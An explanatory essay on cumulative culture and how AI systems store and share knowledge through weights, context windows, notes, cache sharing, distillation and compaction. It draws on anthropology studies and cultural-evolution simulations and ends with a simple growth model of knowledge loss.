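# Exact copying and knowledge sharing among AI systems: what it speeds up and what still limits it

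## What makes human knowledge accumulate, and how do AI systems hold theirs?

Human knowledge grows because people learn from one another and keep what earlier people worked out. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technology built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. But learning from others is slow, and a good deal gets lost. AI systems keep most of what they have learned in files that computers can copy exactly, so they might build up improvements faster than people do.

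In Langda, a village in the mountains of Indonesian Papua, men make stone adze heads by striking flakes off a block. *The Social and Cultural Context of Stone-knapping Skill Acquisition* (Stout 2005) describes how they learn. A boy traditionally began at 12 or 13, after first following the adze makers to the quarry and bringing them food. He trained for several years, and reaching the highest level could take ten years or more. Each craftsman can recite the masters through whom the craft was passed down to him. The longest list has fourteen names and goes back to a half-mythical founder, and everyone after the founder had to learn the craft anew.

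In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that hold what it learned in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*), which made it the largest model available in this way at the time. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 21 minutes. With suitable hardware, every copy can do whatever the original can, no matter how many are made.

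### The ratchet

In the 1990s, the psychologist Michael Tomasello borrowed the word "ratchet", a toothed wheel that turns only one way, for the process by which a population keeps improvements and builds on them. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013) gives Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, as one example from the history of technology. The gin separated short-staple cotton from its seeds, and it built on a long line of Indian machines that did the same for long-staple cotton.

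Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, compared competing definitions and found four shared conditions: someone changes a behaviour or tool, others learn the change from that person, the change makes the behaviour or tool work better, and the process repeats so that improvements build on one another. The last condition excludes many cases. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food introduced by experimenters, but no meerkat has developed the tradition further.

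Dean and colleagues also distinguish between accumulating knowledge and improving it. A group that learns about more and more edible plants has a longer list, but nothing on the list has become more complex or more efficient. Similarly, Hugging Face's *Models* listing showed about 3.19 million models in late October 2026, but that number alone does not establish that any of them improves on another. Some were at least made by copying and changing a finished model rather than training one from scratch, which is a way improvements could accumulate. The models trending at the time included two altered versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uploaded by people outside DeepSeek, one compressed and the other modified to refuse fewer requests.

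Other animals come up with new behaviours, but unlike humans, they barely build on them. Tomasello's explanation was that they struggle to retain them. In a 1999 passage quoted in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* (Charbonneau, 2019), he wrote that for many species the difficult feat is the "stabilizing ratchet component" and not the creative one. Humans imitate accurately and also have language and teaching, so a learner ends up close enough to the original for the next improvement to start from there. This closeness is usually called fidelity. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) later supported Tomasello's idea with a simulation.

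The claim that this sets humans apart has since weakened somewhat. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, researchers flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. After five "generations", the pairs flew shorter routes than birds without any turnover, which meets all four conditions. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor high fidelity is unique to humans. Charbonneau raises a more basic problem, that there is no common scale for measuring fidelity and the standard definitions just substitute a synonym such as "accuracy". These objections weaken the claim about human uniqueness more than the idea that keeping improvements matters. The pigeons were also improving only a route home, which has a fixed optimum, while human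 technology keeps creating new things to improve. Charbonneau's measurement problem mostly disappears for computer files, since a program can compare two files bit by bit and count the differences.

### Where people lose time and knowledge

Speech is a slow way to share knowledge, at about 150 words a minute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has contrasted this limited rate with how much digital copies can exchange. Writing lets one person reach many readers, but each reader still has to spend time reading.

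Much of what a skilled person can do is also hard to put into words. Apprentices in Langda know they have to shape the ridge along the back of an adze head, but Stout found that they avoid working on it because the angles are difficult and they lack the control. The waste flakes show that experienced men reliably strike a small target with great force, and their adze heads come out longer, narrower and more regular. Learning the right steps takes far less time than learning to carry them out. Stout even rejects the usual talk of "transmitting" technical knowledge. "Knowledge and skills are not objects to be passed around," he writes; people have to develop them, with help from those around them. That seems right about people, but much less clearly so about a neural network, whose skills are stored in a file.

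Each person has to develop the skill for themselves, so every generation repeats the work. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Ache, hunter-gatherers whose marksmanship does not peak until the age of 40. In some of the mathematical models that Mesoudi and Thornton review, people acquire traits in a fixed order, each depending on the one before. As culture advances in these models, there is more to learn, so learning takes more effort, which can slow further progress.

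Not all of those years go into learning, however. *Is there more to human social learning than enhanced facilitation?* (Dallos, 2021) collects cases in which masters prolong apprenticeships. Baule apprentices in Ivory Coast spend years on basic weaving skills that visiting American students picked up in three days. Masters keep secrets, hand out the work in fragments and discourage questions, because a pupil who catches up threatens their standing. The adze makers told Stout that their skill was too valuable to teach outside the close family. Basic weaving is presumably much easier than fine stonework, so the three days are not a fair comparison with Langda's ten years. Still, part of the human delay comes from people guarding what they know. Copyable files do not end this, since companies guard knowledge too when they keep their weights private and sell access through a paid interface.

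An innovation that nobody else has learned disappears when the innovator dies, as Mesoudi and Thornton point out, or when the group breaks up. Whole technologies can be lost this way. The best-known example is Tasmania, where people lost complex tools that earlier inhabitants had made. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, gives the usual explanation that changes in the population made these tools harder to preserve. Small or isolated groups are most at risk because they have fewer experts to learn from and fewer learners to carry a skill on. Living experts can also lose a skill if they stop practicing. The men of Langda say that a man's hand will "grow heavy" without constant practice.

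### Where an AI system keeps what it has learned

A language model holds knowledge in three places, which differ in how long they last and in what it takes to change them.

The first is the weights. In training, a program has the network predict text or attempt tasks, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming ability and habits of working through a problem, all mixed together. Researchers can sometimes trace part of this, but nobody can open the file and read what the model has learned. In Kimi K3, each weight takes up about four and a half bits, going by the size of the download, and the model uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text it processes.

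A model's weights therefore hold something close to what the Langda apprentice lacks, because a copy of them carries the ability itself, including the parts that nobody could write down.

Once developers release a model for use, its weights normally stay the same unless it is trained further. The model may spend all day working on somebody's accounts and find out a great deal about them, but its weights will be unchanged in the evening. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral, a French AI company, gave the model three extra weeks of training before releasing the weights in October 2026, and its scores on coding and cyber defence rose. Everyone who downloaded the weights got the benefit of that training without repeating it. AI still has its own form of relearning, though. When developers design a network with a different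 internal layout, the old weights generally do not fit it, so they train the new one largely from the start. The data, the code and the developers' own experience carry over more easily.

A company can run thousands of instances (running copies) of a model at once from the same weights, each serving a different customer. Apart from some randomness in word choice, these instances differ only in the text each one is processing. That text is the second place where a model holds knowledge, and it is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window has to fit the instructions, any documents the user supplies and whatever the model has written so far. Kimi K3's window is a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 750,000 English words, which would take more than eighty hours to speak aloud.

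An instance can learn quickly within its context. If a programmer explains early on that the company's date fields are unreliable, the model can account for that during the rest of the job. But the lesson exists only in that text. If nobody saves it before the session ends, it is lost, and the next instance will have the same trouble with the date fields. Knowledge is lost in the same way when an innovator dies without a pupil, but with instances this can happen many times a day.

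The third place AI systems hold knowledge is in ordinary files outside the model. AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves, can write notes about what they tried. They can also keep skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads when a particular kind of job comes up. These files outlast the instance that wrote them and are as easy to copy as any others. But a note has no effect until an instance reads it, and reading it uses up part of the context window. Saved notes are also of little use to an agent that cannot find the right one. And because notes contain only what somebody managed to put into words, they are more like a list of the steps in making an adze than the skill of making one.

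Code gets around part of this. Once an agent has written a working program to clean up those date fields, other agents can run it without learning how it works, and running it takes much less context than reading an explanation.

### New ideas, selection and retention

Accurate copying cannot produce cumulative culture alone. A population that copied perfectly and did nothing else would stay exactly where it was.

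Lewis and Laland distinguish three sources of new ideas: inventing something from scratch, modifying something that exists, and combining two existing things. Combination seems to matter more and more in human technology. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study of American patents which found that inventions combining earlier ones have made up a growing share since 1870. They also describe an influential model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, and improvements come from lucky guesses and errors. Exact copying removes copying errors as a source of variety, so AI systems have to get new material from further training, different experience or deliberate experiment.

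Selection decides which new ideas spread. People often select ideas by copying whoever seems most successful, and Derex notes that a technology can improve this way even when nobody understands why it works. The method fails when people misjudge what success looks like. Singh and colleagues give the example of baseball scouts, who for years rated players on easily seen traits and undervalued others that helped win games. Similarly, they argue that magical practices persist because people judge them effective.

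The remaining part is retention, where files have their great advantage. Singh and colleagues think research on human culture has focused too much on retention. They write that theoretical work suggests the factors that help produce new traits matter just as much as those that preserve them, and that accurate copying only helps learners who are willing to drop their old way of doing things. If this also holds for AI, the gain from exact copying depends on what there is to copy, because a file copies just as exactly when the lesson in it is wrong. The question is what changes when retention becomes nearly perfect, and how far the supply of new ideas and the means of judging them can keep up.

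## What can one AI copy pass to another without loss?

Geoffrey Hinton has made the best-known case that exact copying gives AI a large advantage over people. A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, and those strengths are useful only in that brain, since no other has the same neurons wired the same way. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A successor can learn it only by imitating the old brain's outputs, which he describes as "a slow and painful process".

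Digital computation is "immortal" in the same vocabulary because anyone who has stored a model's weights can restore the model, even if fire destroys every computer it ran on. This works because engineers build digital computers precisely enough that the same model runs on physically different machines. Hinton says the copies all work exactly the same way, which is very nearly true. The files are identical, but different chips can add up a long list of numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits and occasionally a word of the output.

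Digital systems that can share knowledge by exact copying use a lot of energy. At a panel that MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) recorded in October 2023, Hinton said digital intelligence was probably a better form of intelligence, but one that could never have evolved because it uses so much power. He had come to this view that spring while thinking about how to make computers more efficient. *Mortal Computation* (2023) uses the same distinction to argue nearly the opposite, that AI as general as human intelligence may need mortal computation. This disagreement is about how to build such an AI and doesn't affect Hinton's point about sharing.

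Hinton compared how much information people and copies of a neural network can share in *Five Decades of Neural Networks with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an episode of Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* A sentence conveys perhaps 100 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and people share about 10 bits a second if they are lucky. Copies of a neural network can each study different data and work out how their weights should change. They then pool these adjustments and all apply the same result, so they stay identical. Hinton estimates that with a trillion weights, one such exchange conveys on the order of a trillion bits. A person talking at 10 bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to convey that much.

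Hinton concludes that digital copies are "billions of times" better at sharing. His abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* says "millions", so neither figure looks like a measurement, and the trillion seems to come from counting one bit per weight. More importantly, this exchange happens while developers are training a model. Instances serving customers normally have fixed weights and don't share knowledge this way. Hinton expects the advantage to grow as AI agents start acting in the real world, where nobody can speed up experience but thousands of copies can gather it in parallel. The copies would then have to keep learning while they work.

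### Seven channels

Copies have several other ways of passing things on. Some of them work between different models too.

| Channel | What it carries | What it loses | What sender and receiver need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole weights | Everything training put into the model | Nothing in the file, but it leaves out whatever an instance has learned since | The same network design, software to run it and enough hardware |
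| Weight changes | What further training added | Nothing, if the sender transmits every changed number | Exactly the same earlier version of the weights |
| Code | A procedure that other agents can run without understanding it | The reasons behind it and the alternatives its writer rejected | Compatible software, and data in the format the code expects |
| Written notes | Facts, instructions and lessons that fit into words | Skill, and any detail the writer left out | A common language, some shared background and room in the reader's context window |
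| Internal activations | A text in the form a model has already processed | Nothing between identical copies, some detail between different models | The same model, or a trained translator between two models |
| Distillation | Behaviour that the teacher model displays on the training examples | Whatever the examples don't bring out or the student can't reproduce | The teacher's outputs and a training run, though the network designs can differ |
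| Summary of a full context window | The gist of the work so far | Details the summary leaves out, for good unless somebody saved the original | A model that can make sense of the summary |

### Sending weights and weight changes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds. Data centres send it faster by using many connections at once. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that updates a trillion-weight model in 1.3 seconds, with 256 training chips sending their shares of the weights directly to the 128 chips that run the model. Existing software can take tens to hundreds of seconds. The receiving chips keep one byte per weight instead of two, so they receive a slightly rounded version rather than an exact copy.

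People who need to copy weights this quickly are usually doing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. The attempts run on separate machines from the training, so the updated weights must be copied to those machines after every training step.

The copies don't need to receive every weight, however. Each training step changes the weights so slightly that, at two-byte precision, most of the stored numbers round back to their previous values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses this to send updates without loss, including over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, and the receiver rebuilds the full set bit for bit. The paper reports about 100 times less traffic, and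 the largest model it measured had 106 billion weights. If that ratio held for a trillion weights, 2 terabytes would shrink to about 20 gigabytes, which takes less than two seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second.

An update of 20 gigabytes is 160 billion bits, much less than Hinton's trillion. But Hinton was talking about the raw adjustments that copies pool during training, before any rounding. At four bytes per weight, those adjustments take up 128 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits, for a model with 32 billion weights.

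A receiver can use weight changes only if it has the exact model version they apply to. The same is true of adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. When several copies have learned different things, averaging their changes is harder than sending them.

Copying an instance's weights doesn't pass on what it has learned while working, because its weights haven't changed. If an agent discovers that the date fields in a company's accounts are unreliable, copying its 2 terabytes of weights won't share that discovery, since every other instance of the model already has the same weights.

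### How much of the file is knowledge?

The file size is only an upper limit on how much information the weights hold, and they seem to hold much less. Researchers have measured this by training small models on random strings. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them, and the improvement measures how many bits it has stored. With more strings, the total rises and then levels off. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which covers hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, puts the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight.

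Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data method, but had the model memorize random labels, and got 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of the other models it tested scored zero on their largest datasets, because training stopped before the adapter had learned any string well enough to count. So the figures differ partly because of how long the researchers trained and what they counted.

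By these figures, a model with a trillion weights would store roughly 100 to 450 gigabytes of information in a 2-terabyte file, or 5 to 23 percent of the file's size. This is a long extrapolation from models hundreds of times smaller, but it is consistent with how far developers can compress weights and keep a working model. The Kimi K3 download, for example, comes to about four and a half bits per weight. For scale, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

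Even these are bits of rote memory, which is an odd measure of usefulness. A rule of grammar takes up little space but is more useful than a million memorized phone numbers. A short message can also be very useful to a reader who already knows the rest. "The date fields are unreliable" is about 100 bits by Hinton's estimate, and an agent starting on those accounts needs it more than a second copy of its own weights. Hinton is comparing how much the channels can carry, so it doesn't follow that copies learn billions of times more from each other than people do.

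### Passing activations directly

In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a 2023 radio interview, Hinton imagined two computers with the same model of the world. People have to use strings of words to share their thoughts, but one of these computers could convey what it was thinking by telling the other which of its neurons were active. Researchers now have something close to this.

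As a language model processes a text, it computes and stores numbers for every token at every layer of the network, and it uses them when it processes later tokens. Engineers call these numbers the KV cache, for "keys" and "values". A copy of the model that receives this cache can continue from the text without processing it again.

Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, while different models generally need some translation. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) looks at pairs of different models that can share caches without translation. Their caches must have the same shape, meaning the same number of layers, the same number of key-value heads per layer (parallel units with their own keys and values) and the same head size. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two models of different sizes from the same family, both have 36 layers,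 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. A matching shape guarantees only that the cache fits, since two models can still use the same slots for different things.

A cache takes up far more space than the text it represents. With those dimensions, a model stores 73,728 numbers for each token (36 × 8 × 128, doubled because there are keys and values), which is about 147 kilobytes at two bytes each. A 750-word note takes up around 5 kilobytes as text and nearly 150 megabytes as a cache.

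If two models are identical, a cache contains no more knowledge than the text it was computed from, even though it is larger. A copy that reads the same text computes the same cache, apart from rounding, so sending the cache only saves the copy from reading the text. An agent passes on less when it sends a short message instead of everything it has read. But it could send the whole transcript, which people cannot do with a day's experience.

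A model can benefit from a different model's cache. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), researchers trained a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 percent higher than for the models on their own and about 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than when they exchanged text, and the answers came 2.5 times faster. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of billions. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) points out that the method works position by position and so assumes that both models have the same context, which agents dividing up a job usually don't. Its alternative compresses the sender's entire cache into a block of fixed size, which again loses some information.

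### Distillation

A model's weights can be reused exactly only in a network of the same design. Distillation can transfer at least some of what the model learned to a network of a different design. Developers collect a teacher model's outputs on a large set of examples, then adjust a student model's weights until its outputs are close to the teacher's. Gwern's *‘knowledge distillation’ directory*, a long reading list, includes the 2006 paper *Model Compression* and a 2015 paper that Hinton co-wrote.

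Hinton calls this kind of imitation slow and painful for brains, but a digital teacher can answer millions of questions at once. A developer with full access to the teacher can also record, along with its answers, the probability it assigned to every possible next word, which shows how close it came to choosing a different one. A competitor who pays for access often gets only the finished text.

The student learns nothing reliable about topics the examples don't cover, and if it is much smaller than the teacher, it may not have the capacity to learn everything. How much is lost depends on the student, the examples and the length of training. Imitation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach.

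### Summaries of a full context window

Agents on long jobs regularly run out of context window. Just before that happens, the software around the agent has a model summarize the work so far, then replaces the original with the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on it, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). The agent is then in much the same position as a new instance that has just read a handover note. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that nothing discarded in compaction reaches the model again for the rest of the session.

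*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summarizing method can be safe. A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, a customer might write the day before the month in one history and the month before the day in another, while both are summarized as "cleaned the date fields". If a later step depends on the order, the agent cannot recover it from the summary. The order would have been easy to include, but only if the writer of the summary had known it would matter. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the context window.

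*Parallel Context Compaction* found, in experiments on four models with 8 to 120 billion weights, that the length of a summary barely depended on the length of the input or on the instructions. So the longer an agent has been working, the larger the share of its context it loses when that context is summarized. Summarizing can also introduce mistakes, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent cannot detect them from the summary alone. *CompAct-Bench*, a November 2026 benchmark, shows that after such losses, agents often repeat work they have already done until their budget runs out.

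### Copying a file and using it

A computer runs weights without interpreting them, so an exact copy of the weights is an exact copy of the ability. Code comes close, but a program that cleans up dates may produce wrong ones, without an error message, if another company uses a different date format. Notes and summaries depend on a reader to interpret them. This is a problem for cumulative improvement because what an instance learned today usually exists only as text, while the knowledge in its weights dates from the last round of training.

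Suppose an agent saves the line "date fields unreliable, sort by invoice number" to a file, and a thousand other instances receive an exact copy. Each instance still has to find the line, perhaps before it has any reason to suspect the dates. It then has to work out whether the warning applies to its current table or to one that somebody has since repaired. Finally, it has to act on the warning, possibly hours later and during another task.

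Putting everything into the context window doesn't solve this. *Slipstream* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information. Engineers call this context rot, and because of it many systems compact their context well before the window is full.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested another remedy, in which the software saved the full context to a file on disk before each compaction. The agent then had both its summary and an exact record of everything it had seen, but it did not consistently perform better than with the summary alone. This result doesn't show whether the tasks rarely depended on the missing details, as the title suggests, or the agents needed those details and failed to look them up.

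## How much does copying accuracy matter to the growth of knowledge?

Small copying errors add up quickly. Suppose an apprentice learns a procedure with 100 steps and has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right. The chance of learning the whole procedure correctly is only 37 percent (0.99 to the 100th power). If the procedure is passed from apprentice to apprentice ten times, the chance that it remains unchanged is about 1 in 23,000. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, that chance is 37 percent, and with 99.99 percent it is 90 percent. A computer can copy a file ten thousand times without changing it.

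The example understates how well people can preserve a procedure, because it assumes that each master has only one pupil and that nobody fixes mistakes. With ten apprentices per master, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one learns all 100 steps correctly. If the next generation can tell who that is and learns from that person, the procedure has about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten generations. Learners can also work out missing steps. Derex mentions experiments in which people kept improving simple tools without copying how their predecessors had made them, because they could tell how to make a tool by looking at the finished one.

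But repairs get harder as knowledge grows. A learner who copies each step with 99 percent accuracy makes, on average, one mistake in a 100-step procedure and ten in a 1,000-step one. In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, Montrey and Shultz (2020) give a reason to think that preserving knowledge matters more than refining it: the more a population knows, the more it has to rediscover when transmission fails. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) examines a similar limit in a search that builds a string of characters by keeping the correct ones. If the search loses correct characters too often, cumulative selection becomes impossible.

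AI models can lose knowledge when they learn from each other's text instead of copying weights. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text generated by the one before. After twelve generations, four in five of the rarer words had disappeared from the text. When 10 percent of each generation's training text came from the book itself, about half of the rarer words survived.

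### The threshold in Lewis and Laland's simulation

Lewis and Laland asked whether losing less knowledge matters more than having more new ideas. Their simulation tracks which traits (skills or tools) a population has, but not who has them. The population can invent ten "seed" traits from scratch and starts with two of them. It then either invents a seed trait, combines two of its traits, modifies one or loses one.

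Each run has 5,000 events. Combining or modifying traits leaves the originals on the list. A modified trait is about as useful as the original, and a combination is about as useful as the better of its two parts, give or take a small random amount. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. The researchers tried many mixes of the four kinds of event, with losses making up 20 to 70 percent of events, and ran each mix ten times.

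When losses made up more than half of events, populations sometimes had no traits left at all. At exactly half, a little culture built up, and at 40 percent there was much more. Below that, it seemed impossible for culture not to accumulate, as long as the population did some combining or modifying. Lewis and Laland then boiled down the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits to a single score. The loss rate explained 75 percent of the variance in that score, compared with 30 percent for combination and 10 percent for modification. Invention from scratch had no significant effect. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers analysed each rate separately, although a change in one rate affects the others.)

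The threshold is one half largely because an event generally adds or removes one trait, so a population breaks even when half of the events are losses. With 40 percent losses, it gains 0.2 traits per event on average, or up to 1,000 over a whole run. With 60 percent, it keeps losing traits until it has hardly any. The figure of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a real population could forget half of what it knows in each generation without its knowledge declining. Real populations probably do have some break-even point, though, near which a small change has large effects.

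The 75 percent figure also depends on which loss rates the researchers tried. These ran from well below the threshold to well above it, the range where loss makes the most difference. If they had only tried rates between 0 and 10 percent, loss would probably have explained much less and the creative processes more. Well-kept computer files presumably fall within that lower range.

In Lewis and Laland's first simulations, the four probabilities added up to one, so lowering the loss rate also made creative events more common. To separate these effects, they ran a second set of simulations in which each rate could vary independently. The four strongest effects all involved loss, either alone or together with another rate. But modification now had a larger effect than combination, so the evidence for the importance of loss is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the creative processes.

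A more serious caveat is that the simulation doesn't model copying itself. It uses the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, because an earlier model had found that traits last exponentially longer as copying becomes more accurate. This is reasonable on average, but a skill can also disappear because everyone who had it died, however well they taught it. Likewise, an AI agent's notes can be perfectly preserved on a server where no other agent will ever look. Lewis and Laland also point out a lack of data on how accurately different kinds of social learning pass things on, so nobody could say how close any real population was to the threshold.

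### Keeping too much

A low loss rate can also cause problems. When modification was frequent and loss was rare, the simulated populations accumulated many different versions of their traits, including some poor ones, and no best approach took over. Lewis and Laland attribute this to the lack of loss, not to the modification. Something similar could happen if a thousand AI instances each saved their own version of a script for cleaning up dates.

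Winters (2020), in *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, disagrees more directly with Lewis and Laland. In Winters's model, 100 agents try to solve problems, which are strings of As and Bs. Solutions are also strings, and the fewer edits it takes to turn a solution into the problem, the better it is. After ten attempts, the agents move on to longer problems, and a new generation replaces them. The new agents either inherit their parents' solutions or start with none.

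Agents that could only improve their solutions one letter at a time did best when everyone inherited everything, although their progress slowed over time. Those that could also join two solutions together reached the longest problems when only half of them inherited anything. Agents that could only combine solutions made no progress with perfect inheritance. When nobody inherited anything, combining solutions took agents only up to a fixed limit. Winters concludes that some loss helps because it clears away old solutions that keep the population close to what it already knows.

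The result may depend on how this model handles memory. Each agent can hold only four solutions, and an agent that suffers a loss starts with none. Computers can store far more, and AI developers can keep the whole archive while giving some instances a fresh start by having them work without reading it. Old solutions can still hold AI systems back, but that is a reason to be selective about what each instance reads rather than to copy less accurately.

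### When better copying stops helping

Copying can also be more accurate than it needs to be. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models chains of learners who estimate the odds of three outcomes, like the sides of a loaded three-sided die. The true odds are 70, 20 and 10 percent. Each learner sees one roll, updates their beliefs and passes them on to a learner in the next generation. These beliefs are stored as three numbers, roughly counts of how often each outcome has come up.

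The researchers limited how many bits each message could carry and calculated the encoding that would distort beliefs the least within that limit. Sending every belief exactly would take about 13 bits, since the three numbers have a little over 9,000 possible combinations.

With fewer than about six bits, learners after 20 generations did worse than someone who had started from nothing and seen a single roll. They did even worse with two or three bits than with none. The harm from poor communication is easiest to see at zero bits, where every learner receives much the same belief whatever the previous one knew. That belief is typically a count of four for each outcome, which amounts to some confidence that all three are equally likely. Learners need more rolls to correct this wrong belief than they would need if they started with no opinion.

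At channel capacities in the middle range, between about 7.5 and 10 bits, estimates often got worse for a few generations, then improved and finally levelled off. These channels passed on some beliefs accurately but garbled others, including some that learners needed to make further progress. Above about 9 bits, extra capacity made almost no difference, and above 10 the results were very close to those with perfect communication. In the steep part of the curve, a difference of a fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge kept growing or reached a plateau.

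Learners could partly make up for a poor channel by choosing whom to learn from. When they strongly favoured the most successful members of the previous generation, knowledge could grow at lower transmission rates, though it still needed at least about 2 bits. With strong selection, knowledge even grew faster for a while through a moderately lossy channel than through a good one. The lossy channel tended to make beliefs overconfident, and selection then removed the confidently wrong beliefs and spread the confidently right ones.

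Prystawski and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any such chain can do. Suppose the truth is one of H equally likely possibilities. Let C be the total number of bits that the learners pass to one another, and let O be the number of bits about the truth that come from the first learner's starting beliefs and everyone's observations. Then:

chance of ending up wrong ≥ 1 − (the smaller of C and O, plus 1) / log₂ H

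For example, with 1,024 possibilities, log₂ H is 10. If the learners' observations contain only 4 bits of information about the truth, the chain will be wrong at least half the time, even with perfect communication. Once C is larger than O, improving the channel further doesn't lower this minimum error rate, which only more informative observations can do.

The 9-bit figure applies to this task, not to knowledge in general. A small error in an estimate, such as believing the odds are 69 percent instead of 70, does little harm, and later rolls will correct it. But a program with one wrong character may not run at all. Greater accuracy probably keeps helping for longer with programs and long procedures, which is why the apprentice with 100 steps needs so much of it. Prystawski and colleagues call refining an estimate a limited form of cumulative learning compared with inventing new technology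 based on old.

### A small model of growth

A simple equation shows how a threshold and diminishing returns can both be real. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up. Let K be the amount of knowledge a population has. Each year it gains *a* new items and loses a fraction λ (lambda) of what it already has:

change in K per year = *a* − λK

The losses grow with K until they equal the gains, and K levels off at *a*/λ. The apprentice's procedure works the same way if each generation counts as a year. If each generation loses 1 percent of the steps and adds one good new step, the procedure can never get much longer than 100 steps. With no loss, K grows by *a* every year without limit.

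Researchers have published models of much the same form. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* uses one for early human hunters, in which random innovations matter more as population density rises. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) presents a model in which the number of major inventions levels off at a value proportional to the rate of invention divided by the rate of loss. The number of useful combinations depends on the square of that ratio, so halving the loss rate doubles the number of inventions and quadruples the number of combinations. Writing is one of their examples of an invention that reduces loss. In their simulations, such an invention starts a burst of growth towards a higher plateau, and if the population later loses it, the number of tools falls again.

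The table shows how K grows from zero when *a* is 100 items a year.

| Loss rate per year | Ceiling | K after 10 years | K after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 199 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 952 | 6,321 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 995 | 9,516 |
| 0 | None | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Reducing the loss rate from 50 to 10 percent more than triples what the population knows after ten years. Going from 1 percent to zero matters more the longer the process runs. It adds only 5 percent after ten years, because the population is still far below its ceiling of 10,000, but 58 percent after a century.

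This version leaves out the possibility that knowledge helps people discover more. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, argue that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, and that creativity has to increase with the culture that already exists. To include this, suppose that each item also leads to *b* new items a year:

change in K per year = *a* + (*b* − λ)K

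Once K is large, it grows at a rate of about *b* − λ. Suppose *b* is 10 percent. With a loss rate λ of 12 percent, K still levels off. At 9 percent, it grows without limit but takes 69 years to double. Lowering the loss rate to 8 percent halves the doubling time to 35 years, but going from 1 percent to zero only shortens it from 7.7 years to 6.9. At that point, raising *b* to 20 percent would help far more, reducing the doubling time to 3.5 years.

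Over a fixed period, however, cutting the loss rate by one percentage point has the same proportional effect at any starting rate. It makes K about 2.7 times larger after a century, whether the rate falls from 9 percent to 8 or from 1 percent to zero. Near the threshold, the same cut can shorten the population's wait for a given improvement from centuries to decades.

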